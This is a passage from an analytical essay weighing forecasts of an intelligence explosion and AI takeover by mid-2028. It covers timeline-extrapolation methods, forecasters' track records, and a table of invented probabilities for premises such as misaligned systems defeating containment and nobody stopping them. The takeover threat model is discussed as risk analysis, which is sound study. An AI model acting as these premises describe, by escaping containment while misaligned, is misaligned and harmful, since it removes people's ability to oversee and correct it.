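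The division also doesn't account for the order of events. Christiano expects people to lose control during the intelligence explosion, so some of his 10% may cover takeovers by systems that are not yet superintelligent. That would make 30% too high. But superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have only a month to take over before the year ended, so the chance that it eventually does so could be well above 30%.

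"Nearer 10% than 1%" is a statement about orders of magnitude, so a risk of 5% would arguably fit his words, and would lower the result to 15%.

His figure of 50% over three years would mean a risk of about 21% a year if the risk were the same every year, which fits his remark that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%. At that rate, the chance of a takeover by mid-June 2028, near the end of the six-to-18-month window, would be about 31%. But he might well expect the risk to rise as the systems improve, in which case less of it would fall inside the window.

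### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Most extend a recent trend until it reaches the required level.

The first trend is research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. If models keep improving at the recent pace, they would reach the required level in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

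Another method uses researchers' own reports of labour uplift. If the reported uplift grows exponentially, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think the reports may overstate the uplift, but that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, partly because it leaves out the extra speed that automation would bring.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simpler version that the group published in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It dates an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus one and assumes that this doubles at a steady rate:

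t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2x, 20x and five months, which give about 21 months and a date of May 2028.

Small changes in the guesses move the date a long way. In Anthropic's April survey, staff reported an average uplift of 4x for coding. Starting from that figure, the formula gives about 13 months, or September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible figure. Starting there, the formula gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. Disagreement over how much AI helps programmers today can therefore shift the date by more than two and a half years on its own.

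Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation, and got late 2027, again without counting any speed-up from the automation itself. A related method uses the extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which seems to be rising. It gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI was doing little for research a year earlier and the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's toy model also gives 2027, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion.

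The most elaborate method uses the group's own simulation, the AI Futures Model. The group runs it many times with different guesses for the inputs, then keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. The median date among these is February 2027. It gets later when the group also requires a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, since this implies slower growth.

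### Six methods that share their evidence

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The filtered model's 1.7x comes from METR's report, and the group uses that model to decide which inputs are plausible for the research-taste method. The calculation of uplift per index point also depends on how much AI has recently sped up research.

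Suppose there is a one in four chance that METR is badly wrong about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Five methods that all relied on METR would then have a one in four chance of failing together, compared with about one in a thousand if each had a separate one in four chance of error. The alternative explanation from nostalgebraist, that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reasoning training, would undermine several of the methods at once.

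The automation levels and the self-reports depend less on METR, but both rely partly on subjective ratings. The self-reports give the latest date on the list.

The group's August version gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November, even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. The filtered model would therefore keep fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs. Those runs are the best guide to the future if the model's structure is right and the group only chose the wrong inputs, but a result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the structure.

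How much the November result should lower confidence in the model depends on how likely that result was under the alternatives. Someone who was 80% confident in the model in August, and who thinks a better model would have given the result a 20% chance, should now be about 44% confident in the original model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and could not reach strong conclusions. The model may also have been fine, and METR's estimate may be too high.

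### How good is the group's record?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made many checkable predictions, which is unusual and to their credit. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025, they found that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted, but this varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known coding benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Growth in METR's coding time horizon was on schedule compared with the trajectory from the group's model, but a third too slow compared with the one they originally published, which contained an error.

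By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, and used 75% for its own forecasts. Uplift, the speed-up due to AI, lagged the most, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must reflect real progress, but such a large swing in three months shows that uplift, the quantity that matters most to the forecast, is very hard to measure.

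The group's forecast dates moved later after *AI 2027* and have since moved earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. By August it had moved to November 2027.

New data explained part of the April change. Another part came from Kokotajlo's own judgment. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. He may have been right, but no measurement showed that one year was the correct threshold.

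Forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence arrives, so revisions alone don't count against them, though a forecaster who only ever revises in one direction should have moved further the first time. The size of the revisions is more troubling, because a median that shifts by about 18 months in a single quarter is too imprecise to show whether something will happen within a particular 12-month window.

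The forecasters' ranges are more informative than their medians. In August Kokotajlo thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. The three medians spanned more than two years, although the forecasters share a model, a blog and most of their evidence.

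In its August post, the group estimated when the automated coder would arrive using METR's time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group conceded that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. In the same post, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, because this had served him well before, but the surprise that followed in November was towards earlier dates.

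Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without anything close to a superhuman AI researcher. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating can lead to a large error in the predicted date.

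### Did other forecasters do better?

Forecasters who expected slower progress have mostly done worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

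Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI solved one less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

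The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The same proportions would turn Christiano's 12 months into a range of one to three years, ending in late 2029, well after the six-to-18-month window. However, the rule is based on forecasts of AI capabilities, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers.

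Todd found that the cautious majority was right in one important area, the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and it has had little. This fits a pattern in which people underestimate how fast AI masters tasks that a computer can check, but judge much better how slowly companies and governments change. Automating AI research is closer to mastering checkable tasks. Overthrowing a government also involves a good deal of institutional change, so the underestimates of AI's progress in mathematics do not fully apply to forecasts of a takeover.

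### Multiplying the premises

Another way to estimate the risk is to assign a probability to each of the argument's six premises and multiply the probabilities. The values below are invented to show how the result depends on them. Each applies to the period up to mid-2028 and assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
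| AI does most or all AI research | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| The speed-up is sharp and compounds | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The systems are able in general | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Some are misaligned, and months are too short to fix it | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| They can defeat containment | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Nobody stops in time | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| All six | 0.2% | 3.8% | 24% |

The worried reader's answer is about 140 times the doubtful reader's, even though none of the readers holds an extreme view on any single premise. To reach Christiano's 10%, a reader would need to assign each premise a probability of about 68% on average.

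Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose a reader thinks the next few years are equally likely to go very fast or fairly slowly, and gives each of the six premises an 80% chance in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow case. The reader would give any one premise a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the fast case makes all six premises more likely at once, so the correct answer is about 13%, eight times as high.

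The first two premises seem to be linked in this way. Davidson points out that many people took METR's report as a reason to expect automated research sooner, without noticing that it also makes an explosion more likely once research is automated. He changed his view a lot on the timing and moderately on the explosion.

Links between events can also lower the chance that they all happen. If systems misbehave openly, developers and governments have more reason to stop. If misalignment and a failure to stop each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if visible misbehaviour cuts the chance of a failure to stop to 30%, the chance of both is 15%.

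The calculation is shorter for the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. The intelligence explosion they discuss produces AI that outperforms any human expert, so their forecasts already cover roughly the first three premises. If each of the other three has an even chance of being true, Erdil's 20% implies a 2.5% risk that people lose control to systems built before 2029, and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo implies about 6%. Both men would object to the even chances, in opposite directions, because they also disagree about how AI will treat people. That disagreement could affect the final number more than their disagreement about dates. These calculations also leave out every way of losing control that doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

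### What can a responsible sceptic say?

Williams describes a position he calls responsible AI scepticism, and broadly shares it. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving very fast, but they doubt that it will soon automate its own development, that this would quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence would then transform the world almost at once. They do not dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or assume that human minds do something no machine could copy.

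One of their reasons is that the claim starts out improbable, before any benchmark results are considered. Extraordinary events are rare, and this would be the largest and fastest change in human history, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Past failures seem to support them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) publicly catalogues forecasts that did not come true. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Both were wrong despite knowing as much about AI as anyone at the time. Some recent forecasts have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent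 public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September had come true.

A list of mistakes can't show how often such forecasts fail, because it leaves out the successes and the people who wrongly said that something would take decades. Five prominent predictions are also far too few to give a rate. One of the four that failed was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic reported passing that share in its own code for September 2026, so at one company the forecast was off by less than a year. Simon's forecast still hasn't come true more than forty years after its deadline. Both count as misses, but only an error as large as Simon's would do much to reassure someone worried about losing control of AI.

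Williams also cites evidence against his own view. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has been surprisingly accurate. That counts in Kokotajlo's favour, though many people wrote scenarios in 2021, and the ones that came true get the most attention.

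Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He concedes that the other side is right about AI's direction, but this matters less here because a forecast of six to 18 months is about speed, and it fails if sceptics are right about speed alone. Still, he thinks sceptics must accept that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

How much people disagree after seeing the same evidence depends on how likely they thought the claim was beforehand. Suppose one person starts with a 1% chance that the short timeline is right and another with 20%, and both think the events of 2026 were ten times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. The first should now put the chance at about 9% and the second at about 71%, and neither has made a mistake. For both to end up above 90%, the events would have to be about a thousand times as likely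 if the short timeline is right.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) says the main purpose of science is to build up evidence until people's starting views no longer matter. For that reason she has some sympathy with an essay arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, although she strongly disagrees with it about the risk itself. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming human carbon dioxide emissions would cause, and Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments will have to decide what to do while reasonable people still hold views as far apart as 9% and 71%.
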